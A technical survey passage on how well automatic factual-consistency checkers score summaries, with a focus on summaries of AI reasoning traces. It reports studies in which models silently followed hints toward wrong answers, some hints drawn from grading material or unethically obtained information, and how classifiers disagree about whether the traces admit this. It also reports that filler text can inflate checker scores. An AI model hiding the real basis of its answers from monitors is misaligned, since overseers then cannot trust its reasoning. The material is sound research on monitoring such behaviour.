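MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among the nine checkers in this comparison. With nine worked examples in its prompt, o1's score rose further, to 88.7. Its lead over MiniCheck was largest on two sets where checkers must combine several facts or read complex formats such as financial tables (85.3 to 74.9 and 75.1 to 59.3). This gap is a reason to expect small checkers to have trouble with reasoning too.

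Many of the wrong labels marked supported claims as unsupported. Correcting the labels reduced the number of unsupported claims from 47 to 21 among those from AggreFact-CNN, and from 50 to 29 among those from ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions. The leading checkers all score about 60% on ExpertQA, and poor labels may be part of the reason. Some of the 36 errors that the first decision model missed in AggreFact-CNN may also have been supported claims with wrong labels.

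Seo and colleagues warn against applying their overall rate of 16% bad or ambiguous labels to the full datasets, because they had filtered the claims first. Their method also has a bias. The annotators may have been swayed by reading a model's argument against the label before they decided, and they never reviewed mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators. Even so, a lead of one or two points on this benchmark is too small to justify choosing one checker over another.

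### A false alarm about a lecture

After a lecture on machine learning, eleven students wrote down what they found most interesting. One wrote "None", several mentioned discrete and continuous labels, and three mentioned supervised and unsupervised learning. A trained annotator summarised the comments in two sentences. According to the summary, students enjoyed learning about the differences between supervised and unsupervised learning, about the categories of machine learning, and about methods of categorisation and classification.

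Zhong, Elaraby and colleagues (2024) include an example summary in *REFLECTSUMM*, a collection of 17,512 student comments on 782 lectures. They consider the summary accurate, but the basic version of SummaC gave it 0.07 on a scale from −1 (contradiction) to 1 (entailment). The learned version, whose scale starts at 0, gave it 0.21. Both scores would fall below a pass mark of 0.5.

SummaC looks for a single comment that entails each summary sentence, but no comment here entails any of them. The first sentence is about "students", while each comment is about one person. A reader can generalise from the three comments on supervised and unsupervised learning, but SummaC can't combine them because it takes the maximum over single comments. The comments are also hard to use as premises. For example, "Different categories of machine learning" is not a statement, and a reader has to know the question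 to understand it as something a student enjoyed.

The comments support the summary's first sentence if "students" means some students, but three out of eleven aren't enough if it means most of them. A teacher who wants to know what came up would naturally read it as "some students", so it seems fair to call the low score a false alarm on a legitimate abstraction.

The example is also fairly typical of the collection. Human-written summaries averaged 0.25, and summaries by GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher, at 0.26 or 0.27. When all the comments were combined into one premise, the gap widened, with human-written summaries at 0.22 and GPT-3.5 summaries at 0.26 or more. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the scores are low because many comments are fragments, whereas NLI models are trained on complete sentences. They did not test whether the cause is instead that SummaC can't handle a generalisation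 over many comments. One could rewrite each comment as a full sentence, such as "One student found the categories of machine learning interesting", and score the summary again. If the score stayed low, the generalisation would be the likelier cause.

Reasoning traces have both features. The notebook trace contains fragments such as "24 × 3 = 72", and the sentence "It worked out two discounted prices" is true of steps 2 and 3 together but of neither alone. A developer who trained a summariser to raise its SummaC score might therefore teach it to copy single steps and avoid accurate generalisations.

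### From documents to reasoning traces

A model may write a step in its reasoning and later drop it, which rarely happens with a sentence in a news story or government report. A checker could therefore do very well on news without being tested on a case like notebook summary C, which closely matches a step of the trace but gives 70.80, a price the model calculated and didn't adopt. LLM-AggreFact includes one set from research on reasoning chains, REVEAL, and the leading checkers score about 90% on it. But in REVEAL the claims come from the reasoning, and the source they are checked against is still a document.

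The annotators also had to find hallucinations, mark factual errors or rate consistency, and none of these tasks covers what a summary leaves out. Experts did rate the SummEval summaries for relevance, but *TRUE* uses only their consistency ratings. Notebook summary F stops before the model finds the answer key, but it would count as faithful under these rules, and a checker that flagged it would score lower.

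Luo and colleagues describe a news story in which the football pundit Paul Merson criticises a player's selection for England and later, after the player scores, admits that he was wrong. A one-sentence summary reported only the criticism. Three experts each gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency, but ChatGPT, acting as a judge, gave it 1 out of 10, partly because it omitted the change of mind. Luo and colleagues count the low rating as a failure to follow instructions, and it was one by the definition in their prompt. But someone reading a summary of a model's reasoning could need to know that the model changed its mind.

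## Controlled tests of word overlap

Faithful summaries often share more words with their source than unfaithful ones do, so a checker that only counted shared words could still agree with human labels much of the time. To find out whether a checker responds to wording or to facts, researchers change each separately. These tests have shown that overlap measures can score a false summary that copies the source's wording above an accurate paraphrase, and that entailment models, which are supposed to avoid this problem, have also partly learned to rely on overlap.

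### A false copy and a true paraphrase

ROUGE-1 precision is the share of a summary's words that also occur in a second text, here the reasoning trace:

precision = matching words in the summary / all words in the summary

A word that occurs twice in the summary counts twice only if the trace also has it twice.

Step 2 of the notebook trace is "A discount on the whole order gives 64.80". A summary that copies this sentence but changes 64.80 to 70.80 matches seven of the eight words, so it scores 7/8, or 0.88. The correct paraphrase "With everything reduced, the bill comes to 64.80" also has eight words, but only "the" and "64.80" match, so it scores 2/8, or 0.25. The table adds a similar pair for step 4, "The wording does not settle which of the two the shop means".

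| Summary sentence | True of the trace? | Precision against its own step | Precision against the whole trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A discount on the whole order gives 70.80. | no | 7/8 = 0.88 | 8/8 = 1.00 |
| With everything reduced, the bill comes to 64.80. | yes | 2/8 = 0.25 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| The wording does settle which of the two the shop means. | no | 11/11 = 1.00 | 11/11 = 1.00 |
| Either reading fits the rule, so it remains ambiguous. | yes | 1/9 = 0.11 | 3/9 = 0.33 |

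Both false sentences get a perfect score against the whole trace. The figure 70.80 occurs in step 3, so every word of the first sentence is in the trace. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, also gives that sentence a perfect score, because "gives 70.80" is in step 3 too. Deleting "not" in the other false sentence adds no new word, so precision can't fall. Recall, the share of the trace's words that the summary contains, would fall slightly, by the same amount as if the summary had dropped "shop".

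*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) warns that high word overlap can hide a small factual change. Researchers can test a measure for this problem by deliberately adding errors to summaries. *GO FIGURE* (2020) does this with reference summaries, so each original is certain to be at least as consistent with the source as its altered version. A good measure should give lower scores as the summaries become less factual, whatever the type of error. The altered summaries need no human labels.

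Comparing meanings instead of matching exact words doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Before special training, Adeola's embedding model almost always scored a near-copy with one wrong fact higher than a faithful rewrite.

### Similarity to a human-written summary

In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (December 2025) compared 12 ways of summarising documents. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote summaries from a plain prompt and from eight prompts that guided its reasoning, and three reasoning models (o1, o3 and GPT-5) used the plain prompt. They scored the summaries with BERTScore, which measures similarity to a human-written reference summary, and AlignScore, which measures how well the source document supports the summary. The two scores had a correlation of −0.685 (p = 0.014), which suggests, but does not prove, that faithfulness falls as similarity rises.

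That p-value is consistent with a correlation across 12 points, one average for each system. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.90 to −0.18. A correlation between averages doesn't show that, within one system, the summaries most like the reference are the least faithful. The correlation may mainly reflect a difference between two groups. Most of the reasoning prompts had a BERTScore of 85 to 86 and an AlignScore of about 60 to 62, while the reasoning models had a lower BERTScore (82 to 84) and a higher AlignScore. The plain GPT-4.1 prompt did well on both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

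AlignScore is also an automatic measure with biases of its own. Yuan and Zhang collected human ratings for five of the systems, and these agree with AlignScore that GPT-5 was especially faithful. People gave it 4.42 for faithfulness, compared with 3.98 for a method that extracts key sentences first. (An LLM judge gave all five systems between 4.96 and 4.99, which is no help in choosing between them.)

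The result shows that similarity to a reference can't replace a check against the source, because the system with the highest BERTScore would probably have a low AlignScore. Similarity can still be useful, since *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, a 2021 survey, reports that a carefully tuned BERTScore was the best measure on heavily paraphrased news summaries, although its correlation with human judgements was at most 0.5. The result also doesn't cover overlap with the source, which is what matters for a reasoning summary that has no human reference.

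### The same shortcut in entailment models

An NLI model receives the words in order, including any "not", so it has the information it needs to reject the false copies in the table. But people who write entailed sentences tend to reuse words from the premise, so a model can do well in training by treating overlap as a sign of entailment.

In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set called HANS to check whether classifiers had learned this shortcut. Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. The set targets three versions of the shortcut, shown here with new examples.

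| Shortcut | Hypotheses it accepts | Premise | False hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from the premise's words | The shop paid the customer | The customer paid the shop |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words from the premise | The note about the rule settled the answer | The rule settled the answer |
| Constituent | Any complete clause or phrase in the premise | If the discount covers four notebooks, the price is 70.80 | The discount covers four notebooks |

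The last row is close to notebook summary C, which takes a price that the model only considered and presents it as the answer.

Leading classifiers of the time accepted most of the false hypotheses in HANS. A newer classifier could do much better on HANS and still rely on word overlap. The sentences in HANS come from templates, so a developer can add similar ones to the training data, and the classifier may then learn only those constructions. Utama and colleagues point out that a classifier relying on overlap would label heavily copied summaries as consistent. Errors in real summaries are therefore a better test.

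Zhang and colleagues looked at sentences that annotators had marked as unfaithful in summaries of scientific papers and government reports. A good checker should give all of these sentences a low score, but entailment scores rose with the share of word pairs a sentence had in common with its premise. Sentences with little overlap mostly scored low, and many with high overlap scored close to 1.

In one high-scoring error, the summary swapped "federal" and "nonfederal" land when describing memorials with "medium" federal involvement. According to the report, these memorials are either on federal land without federal funding or on nonfederal land with help from a federal agency. The swap reverses both descriptions but leaves the vocabulary almost unchanged. In another case, a report credited one agency with about 90% of a set of projects, but the summary credited two agencies jointly.

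Word overlap may not fully explain these wrong scores. A sentence that copies most of its words from the source usually contains a smaller error than one that copies few, and small errors are harder to detect. Separating the two explanations would require planting the same error in a copied sentence and in a reworded one.

### Longer premises and higher scores

Average scores for unfaithful sentences also rose with the length of the premise. Zhang and colleagues ranked the source sentences by how well they matched each summary sentence, then built premises from the top one, the top two and so on up to ten. Scores rose even though each added sentence was a weaker match than the one before. The rise can't continue indefinitely with every method, because their whole-document baseline scored most faithful sentences near zero.

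Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, found a similar increase for summaries in general. They retrieved the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence and scored the summary sentence against each one, first alone, then with one neighbouring sentence on either side, then with two. On legal judgments, AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 to 0.52 to 0.64, and MiniCheck's from 0.47 to 0.53 to 0.60. The average for the basic version of SummaC rose only from 0.36 to 0.39, and on computer science papers MiniCheck's average fell slightly.

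Mujahid and colleagues call the increases improvements, reasoning that legal arguments often extend over several sentences. That may be right, but they had no human labels, and Zhang and colleagues showed that longer premises can also raise the scores of false sentences. Either way, the choice of window matters, because with a pass mark of 0.5 it changes MiniCheck's average for the same legal summaries from a fail to a pass.

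### What else raises or lowers a score

Some older checkers seem to have measured little more than copying. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) compared two trained checkers, FactCC and DAE, with density, which measures the length of the passages a summary copies from its source. Density agreed with human ratings about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC. Both checkers correlated more strongly with density than with the human ratings they were supposed to predict.

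Better training data can reduce a classifier's reliance on word overlap. Utama and colleagues divided FactCC's test examples into five groups by overlap and compared a classifier trained on their own planted errors with one trained on FactCC's rule-made errors. The classifier trained on their examples relied less on overlap.

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested newer checkers. They trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. Summaries counted as easy if the classifier was confident and correct, and as hard if it was confident and wrong. All six checkers did best on the easy summaries. The learned version of SummaC declined sharply on the others, while MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini (an OpenAI model used as an LLM judge) declined less but still had trouble with the hard ones. Part of the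 decline could come from bad labels. If an annotator wrongly marked a copied, accurate sentence as unfaithful, the classifier would probably disagree, and the sentence would count as hard.

Ramprasad and Wallace's next experiment avoids much of this difficulty. They took summaries that people had labelled as inconsistent, each with a minimally corrected version, and had GPT-4 make harmless changes to the wording. A good checker's score should rise after the correction and stay level after the harmless changes. Only the GPT-4o-mini judge's scores did both reliably. Harmless changes could move the scores of several of the specialised checkers more than a real correction did.

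One change added a random sentence from the source to the summary, leaving the original error in place. This often raised scores at least as much as correcting the error did. Averaging sentence scores explains part of the effect. If a summary's only sentence is false and scores 0.10, adding a copied sentence that scores 0.98 brings the average to 0.54, just over a pass mark of 0.5. A summary of model reasoning could likewise score higher by copying "24 × 3 = 72", even if it badly misreported the reason for the answer.

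Rewording a summary with negation could lower its score even when the meaning stayed the same. One summary said that a student "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day. Changing this to say that the student "did not realize" the test was not on that day often lowered the scores from MiniCheck and UniEval, another trained checker. Mujahid and colleagues found the same problem in long documents. MiniCheck's scores were steady under most of their seven edits meant to preserve meaning, but it had difficulty with equivalent negations, especially in legal texts. UniEval had difficulty with them in all three of their collections. A language model wrote the edits in both studies, so some may have changed the meaning. Mujahid and colleagues checked theirs with an NLI model, but that model could have the same weaknesses they were testing for.

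Adding text that reports no facts can raise a summary's score. Ramprasad and Wallace searched high-scoring summaries for common word pairs and found "the document" and "document discusses". They then added sentences such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses" to other summaries. In one example, AlignScore's rating of a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76. They chose that example because it was striking. The average gain was 0.1 to 0.15 for the NLI-based and specialised checkers, about as much as from correcting a factual error.

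Adding "The model considered" to each step of a trace before scoring puts identical wording into many premises and hypotheses. Developers who do this should check that the shared words don't also raise the scores of false summaries.

The GPT-4o-mini judge was hardly affected by filler, but it sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source. It scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source was an ordinary Wikipedia text. This rose to 3.1% when Ramprasad and Wallace used sources with facts altered so that the unsupported summary was true in the real world. A judge with this bias might prefer a summary that silently corrects mistakes in a reasoning trace.

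### Three classifiers and 10,276 traces

A keyword detector, the crudest overlap measure, looks for fixed words or phrases and ignores the rest of the text. For the notebook trace, one might search each summary for "answer key". The detector would accept the false summary "It ignored the answer key" and reject the accurate summary "It took the price from a note in the prompt".

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared a keyword detector with two other classifiers on reasoning traces. The traces came from a companion study, *Lie to Me*, in which 12 models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer, then asked whether its trace acknowledged the hint. Each classifier gave a different rate:

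- The first searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the traces.
- The second starts with the same patterns and sends any trace without a match to a panel of three language models, which decides by majority vote. Its rate was 82.6%.
- The third is Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model prompted to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. Its rate was 69.7%.

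The second classifier gave Qwen3.5-27B 98.9%, and Sonnet gave it 68.3%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models by the classifier and seventh by Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth by the classifier and third by Sonnet.

Young attributes the gap between the classifiers to what each one counts. Suppose a trace mentions that a professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and reports arriving at B as well. The classifiers disagree about this trace, though neither result comes from misreading the text. The pattern search classifies the trace as faithful because it mentions the suggestion. Sonnet checks whether the answer depends on the suggestion, and classifies the trace as unfaithful because it presents the answer as the result of independent analysis.

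Other disagreements are about how to interpret a phrase. In one trace, the model wrote that an answer fitted the "expected format". The phrase matched none of the patterns, but Sonnet classified it as an indirect reference to a hint in the question's metadata. Either the pattern search missed an acknowledgement or Sonnet mistook an ordinary phrase for one.

The figures for each type of hint help to separate these two kinds of disagreement.

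| Source of the hint | Traces | Patterns | Patterns and panel | Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another person's opinion | 2,034 | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grading material | 2,829 | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethically obtained information | 3,232 | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All, as reported | 10,276 | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

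For hints from another person, the second classifier alone accepted 883 traces and Sonnet alone accepted two. This one-sided split is strong evidence that they applied different standards. For metadata, Sonnet alone accepted 297 traces and the second classifier alone accepted 151, so missed wording probably explains more of the disagreement. The panel also read at most 4,000 characters of each trace, and some of the 297 acknowledgements may have come after that point.

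Across all the hints, the second classifier alone accepted 2,046 traces and Sonnet alone accepted 722. The two disagreed on 27% of the traces, but their overall rates differ by only 12.9 points because these disagreements partly cancel out.

The number of acknowledgements the patterns missed is less certain. The panel could only add to what the patterns had found, so the rise from 74.4% to 82.6% would mean the patterns missed about 840 cases. But the patterns' rates for the five hint types, weighted by the number of traces, average 81.9%, not 74.4%, which would mean the panel added only about 70 cases. Young's rates for individual models do average about 74.4%, so the two breakdowns contradict each other. This leaves uncertain how much of the gap comes from wording, along with any other result that depends on keywords alone, including the comparison of thinking text with answer text in *Lie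 to Me*.

The study had no human labels to check the verdicts against. All three classifiers also took only the trace as input, so they can show what a model wrote about a hint but not how the hint affected its computation.

### Controls for a study of reasoning summaries

Any study that proposes an entailment measure for reasoning summaries should also score the same examples with ROUGE, density and summary length. If the measure does no better than these, it may be detecting copying. Reporting results separately for low and high overlap, as Utama and colleagues did, also helps, because a good average can hide failure on paraphrases.

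Matched sets of claims are a stronger test. For step 2 of the notebook trace, one could write a true and a false version of the same claim, each in copied and reworded form, which gives four versions. The scores below are invented.

| | 64.80 (true) | 70.80 (false) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A discount on the whole order gives ..." | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| "With everything reduced, the bill comes to ..." | 0.55 | 0.05 |

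The true versions average 0.77 and the false ones 0.33, a difference of 0.44. The copied versions average 0.79 and the reworded ones 0.30, a difference of 0.49. This checker scores the true version higher in each row, so a study that compared only within rows would rate it as perfect. But wording affects its scores more than truth does, and it scores the false copy above the true paraphrase. A study would need several hundred such sets, with people confirming that the reworded versions keep their meaning. The sets should include "not", "only" and "if" as well as numbers.

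The same sets can test for the other influences. Adding irrelevant steps to the trace, or a sentence such as "The model worked through the problem" to the summary, should leave the scores almost unchanged. To test an LLM judge, some traces should contain an arithmetic error, and each of these should have one summary that reports the error and another that corrects it. The judge should rate the first summary higher.

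A study that uses keywords should also ask the same LLM judge separately whether the text mentions the hint and whether it gives the hint as a reason for the answer. If the keyword result differs from the judge's first answer, that suggests the keywords or the judge handled the wording incorrectly. A difference between the judge's two answers comes from the choice of definition. Young ran Sonnet on all 10,276 traces for $48.99, so this check is affordable.

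People should then label a random sample of the cases where the classifiers disagree. With 300 cases, the study could estimate to within about six percentage points how often each classifier was right. People should also label some cases where the classifiers agree, because they may be making the same mistake.

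## Tests on step-by-step reasoning

Researchers have also used entailment and similarity scores on reasoning text, mostly to test whether the reasoning is sound by checking a step against the problem or earlier steps. Checking a summary of reasoning has a different aim, because a faithful summary of bad reasoning has to report the bad steps. The tests are still useful because they show how well the scores work on reasoning that contains arithmetic, changes of mind and gaps.

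### ROSCOE

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) built ROSCOE, a suite of 18 scores for step-by-step reasoning. They read explanations by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and sorted the faults into nine types: bad grammar, wrong facts about the problem, invented information, redundant steps, repeated steps, missing steps, incoherence, gaps in common sense and arithmetic errors.

Two of ROSCOE's four groups of scores rely on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts. The basic quantity is how well a reasoning step hᵢ matches its closest sentence sⱼ in the problem:

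align(hᵢ) = (1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)) / 2

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which runs from −1 to 1. ROSCOE averages this over the steps and calls the result "faithfulness". This is a third meaning of the word, because the score compares the reasoning with the problem statement, not with a summary or the model's computation. Other embedding scores check for repeated steps or compare the whole chain of steps with the whole problem.

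The third group has two scores from an NLI model. One looks for contradictions between the steps and the problem. The other, self-consistency, compares each step with every earlier one:

self-consistency = 1 − max P(contradiction | hᵢ, hⱼ), over all pairs with j < i

A single strong contradiction brings the score close to zero. A "neutral" verdict costs nothing, so an invented step passes unless it contradicts another one. (The fourth group measures fluency and grammar.)

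Self-consistency was designed for short chains. On long traces, classifier errors accumulate faster than they do with SummaC, because self-consistency compares every pair of steps. Six steps make 15 pairs and 1,000 steps make 499,500, so even a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 pairs would give almost every long trace a score near zero.

Golovneva and colleagues tested the scores in two ways. First, they used 12 rules to plant errors in half of the worked solutions from six datasets. Eight rules work on any text, for example by removing a step, swapping two steps, negating a step or inserting a step from another solution. The other four change numbers or operations in maths solutions. For the second test, five experts labelled the errors in 965 chains written by language models. The researchers had first tried crowd workers, whose labels were inaccurate even when they were paid more than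 $30 an hour.

The table shows the range of Somers' D, a rank correlation, across datasets. For a yes-or-no label, it equals 2 × AUC − 1, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

| Scores | Based on | Planted errors | Experts' labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic alignment | Embeddings of steps and words | 0.76 to 1.00 | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Semantic similarity | Embeddings of steps and whole texts | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.41 to 0.82 |
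| Logical inference | NLI model | 0.29 to 0.92 | 0.35 to 0.58 |
| Language coherence | Fluency and grammar models | 0.36 to 0.86 | −0.21 to 0.52 |
| ROUGE-L | Shared words | 0.11 to 0.37 | −0.48 to 0.56 |

The NLI scores did poorly on maths. On competition problems their best D was 0.33, which is an AUC of 0.67, while both embedding groups were above 0.92.

These figures overstate how well all the scores perform, because each is the best result for any score in the group on any type of error. The perfect 1.00 comes from a dataset where the repetition scores caught every duplicated step, which a plain text comparison could also do. Some error types are so rare in the experts' labels that a best result could depend on very few chains. On DROP, a set of reading-comprehension questions, only two of the 210 chains had a repeated step and only two had an arithmetic error.

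The results also show a risk in training on planted errors. Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned their embedding model on solutions with the same kinds of errors that they later tested. On one arithmetic dataset, this raised the alignment scores' best D from 0.52 or less to 0.88. But on expert-labelled chains, an off-the-shelf embedding model did better than the fine-tuned one on all five datasets, for example 0.80 against 0.52 on ESNLI, a set of NLI pairs with explanations. Fine-tuning apparently made the alignment scores worse at finding real errors, and training a checker on faults planted in reasoning summaries could have the same effect.

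Thresholds didn't transfer between datasets. A threshold of about 0.95 on one similarity score separated chains with a repeated step from clean ones in EntailmentBank, a set of science proofs. The same threshold would have flagged nearly every chain in EQASC, a set of commonsense explanations, whether or not it contained an error.

### The missing step

The most common fault was a missing step, which the experts found in 396 of the 965 chains (41%). The next most common, a wrong fact about the problem, occurred in 165. A removed step was also the only planted error that ROSCOE did not detect consistently across datasets when it had no reference solution. Its most versatile score, which compares the embedding of the whole chain with that of the whole problem, responded to ten of the 12 kinds of planted error, but not to removed steps.

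In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find how many pairs of legs there are on a farm with 10 two-legged and 15 four-legged animals. The answer is 40. A reasoning chain that stops at 80 legs leaves out the division by two, but all its statements are true and consistent.

For self-consistency, the failure follows from the formula. Removing a step leaves a subset of the original pairs, so the highest contradiction probability can't increase, which means the score stays the same or rises. A summary that drops steps also benefits, as it does under the forward test.

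ROSCOE can find missing steps when it has a reference solution. It then looks for the reference step with the weakest match in the chain:

missing step = minᵢ align(rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is a step of the reference, and the formula compares it with its closest step in the chain. A reasoning summary always has a reference, the trace, so the formula can test coverage using embeddings instead of entailment. Suppose a developer applies it to the notebook trace and summary F, "It found 72, then 64.80 with the discount on the whole order". Steps 4 and 5 of the trace, about the unclear wording and the answer key, would have weak matches in F, so F would get a low score.

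But step 3, where a discount on only four notebooks gives 70.80, might match strongly, because F also has a sentence about a discount and a price. The two sentences may have nearly the same embedding even though the discounts differ. The minimum is also too strict for a long trace, which will contain many remarks like "Let me check that again" that a good summary would leave out. Weighting the steps, as in weighted coverage, would avoid this problem.

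### Contradictions between neighbouring sentences

The contradiction check in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, called local logical coherence, is narrower. It splits a response into sentences and runs a small NLI model on each pair of adjacent sentences. The score is 1 minus the share of pairs that the model labels as contradictions, averaged over all responses. The check compares parts of a trace with each other, not with a summary.

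The notebook trace has six steps and so five neighbouring pairs. If the classifier labelled the two prices in steps 2 and 3 as contradictory, the trace would score 0.8. If the model had written another sentence between those steps, they would no longer be neighbours, and the score could be 1. Checking only neighbours keeps the number of comparisons small but misses contradictions between steps that are further apart.

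The study ran seven models on 975 questions. DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered 90% of the questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its coherence score on them was 0.68, so the classifier found a contradiction in 32% of the pairs of neighbouring sentences in an average response. The classifier probably reads changing quantities as contradictions, since a model that contradicted itself that often would be unlikely to get so many answers right. "She has 16 eggs" and "She has 9 eggs" conflict if they describe the same moment, but in a maths problem she may have eaten some in between. The seven models' average coherence scores fit this explanation, at 0.73 on GSM8K and 0.89 on StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions about everyday knowledge.

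Coherence and accuracy had almost no correlation across 28 combinations of model and dataset (r = −0.083). The paper interprets this as a sign that coherence captures information that accuracy misses. That may be so, but a score made up largely of false alarms would also be nearly uncorrelated with accuracy. A human check of the contradiction labels could have distinguished between these explanations, but the study reports none.

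The score also favours short answers, since a one-sentence response automatically gets 1. Phi-2, a small model, had the highest coherence and the lowest accuracy of the seven models. Most of the larger models were limited to 256 tokens per response, so the results may not apply to traces of many thousands of tokens.

### Premises of several sentences

A forward test on a trace needs a classifier that can combine information from several sentences. Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*, tested this ability on ten datasets. Three contain standard NLI pairs. Five contain passages with questions, and the researchers turned each possible answer into a statement that the passage either supports or doesn't. The last two, Entailer and ECQA, use a written explanation as the premise and the answer it is meant to justify as the hypothesis.

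The table gives the average F1 for the two labels on 100 examples from each dataset.

| Checker | Three NLI sets | Five sets of passages | Entailer | ECQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, trained on NLI data | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Flan-T5-xxl, a general open model | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| People | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

The conventional NLI model was about as good as GPT-4 on the kind of data it was trained for, but far worse on passages. Good results on standard pairs therefore don't show that a small NLI model will work well on traces.

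All the checkers did badly on ECQA, though its annotators agreed with each other 85% of the time. The low scores may be due more to the statistic than to the task. If nearly all the examples have the same label, a checker can be right almost every time and still score below 0.5, because its F1 for the rare label is zero.

Sanyal and colleagues then sorted 400 examples by the kind of reasoning they required. People were slightly better than GPT-4 when one simple step was enough, but GPT-4 was clearly better when the checker had to combine several pieces of information. One such example required working out from a long sentence about the film *Joe* that the story was a book first. More recent models have probably widened this lead. This casts doubt on human labels for reasoning summaries, because people who lose track of a paragraph will lose track of a long trace more often. Some apparent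 errors by a checker may therefore be annotators' mistakes.

The researchers also fine-tuned one version of Flan-T5 to label each hypothesis and another to choose the better-supported of two hypotheses. On datasets not used to train either version, the comparison version scored 0.82 and the labeling version scored 0.79. A developer choosing between two summaries of the same trace needs that kind of comparison.

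In one test, a model answered multiple-choice questions several times and gave its most frequent answer. Accuracy rose by 6% on average when the fine-tuned checker first removed reasoning that didn't support the answer it led to. Whether the reasoning entails the answer therefore helps predict whether the answer is correct. It doesn't show that the model used the reasoning, and it doesn't measure whether a summary of the reasoning is accurate. In the notebook trace, step 6 states the answer, so the trace entails "The answer is 64.80" whatever the other five steps contain.

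### Ratings of shortened traces

Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *R3*, collected human ratings of how well summaries matched the reasoning traces they summarised. They were training models to grade responses and explain the grades, using traces in which DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, worked out what grade a response deserved. When a trace and its final verdict together exceeded 4,096 tokens, GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, summarised the trace.

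Five of the paper's authors rated summaries for faithfulness on a scale of 1 to 3. A 3 meant the summary captured all the necessary steps without distortions or crucial omissions. A 2 allowed minor omissions or a slight change of emphasis, and a 1 meant the summary left out key reasoning or introduced incorrect logic. Unlike most of the instructions for rating news summaries, this scale penalizes omissions. The 84 ratings averaged 2.8.

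Some summaries failed seriously despite that average. Anugraha and colleagues report each rater's mean and standard deviation, which we can use to estimate the number of 1s. The first rater's 20 ratings have a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, which is only possible with three or four 1s. The same calculation gives one or two for the second rater, one for the fourth and none for the others. In total, five to seven of the 84 ratings (6% to 8%) were 1s. With so few ratings, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%.

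The raters may also have applied different standards. The first gave a 1 to at least three summaries in 20, while the third and fifth gave none in 32. The paper reports no measure of agreement between raters. The raters were also judging their own training data, though they had little reason to hide problems in it.

The sample is also favourable, because the researchers wanted to train only on correct traces and had discarded every trace that ended in the wrong grade before the rating. The ratings therefore don't cover summaries of reasoning that went wrong, which are the ones an auditor would most want to check. The summaries were also meant for training, and the scale defines a 2 as "acceptable for training". A summary may meet that standard even if it omits how the model reached its answer.

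The ratings therefore suggest that a small model can usually shorten a trace without obvious damage, but they aren't enough to estimate an error rate for summaries in general. Anugraha and colleagues collected them to check the training data and didn't compare them with any entailment score. That comparison would require running an entailment measure on the same pairs.

### Sums, symbols and distant references

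Arithmetic is difficult for these measures because changing one character can make a step false, as when "24 × 3 = 72" becomes "24 + 3 = 72". Golovneva and colleagues planted up to three errors in each solution to see whether more errors led to lower scores. On competition maths, the fluency scores and standard text measures hardly changed. The researchers suspect that language models and NLI models find it harder to detect shuffled numbers and swapped operations.

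A short program would do this part of the job more reliably. It could extract every equation from a summary and look for it in the trace, treating 64.8 and 64.80 as equal. This would catch an invented sum, but not notebook summary C, because its figure of 70.80 appears in the trace.

Symbols lose their meaning when a measure scores sentences one at a time. A model may write "let x be the number of notebooks" and then, 3,000 words later, use x for a price. "So x = 24" is useless as a premise unless the right definition comes with it. Splitting the text into sentences can also go wrong, because a program that cuts at every full stop will divide 64.80 into two numbers.

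Code shares almost no words with descriptions of it. The evidence for the claim "It fixed the loop so that it includes the last item" may be a change from "<" to "<=". Photo captions and news stories contain no examples like this for a classifier to learn from. Running the old and new code would show whether the loop now includes the last item, but not whether the model made the change for that reason or while trying to fix something else.

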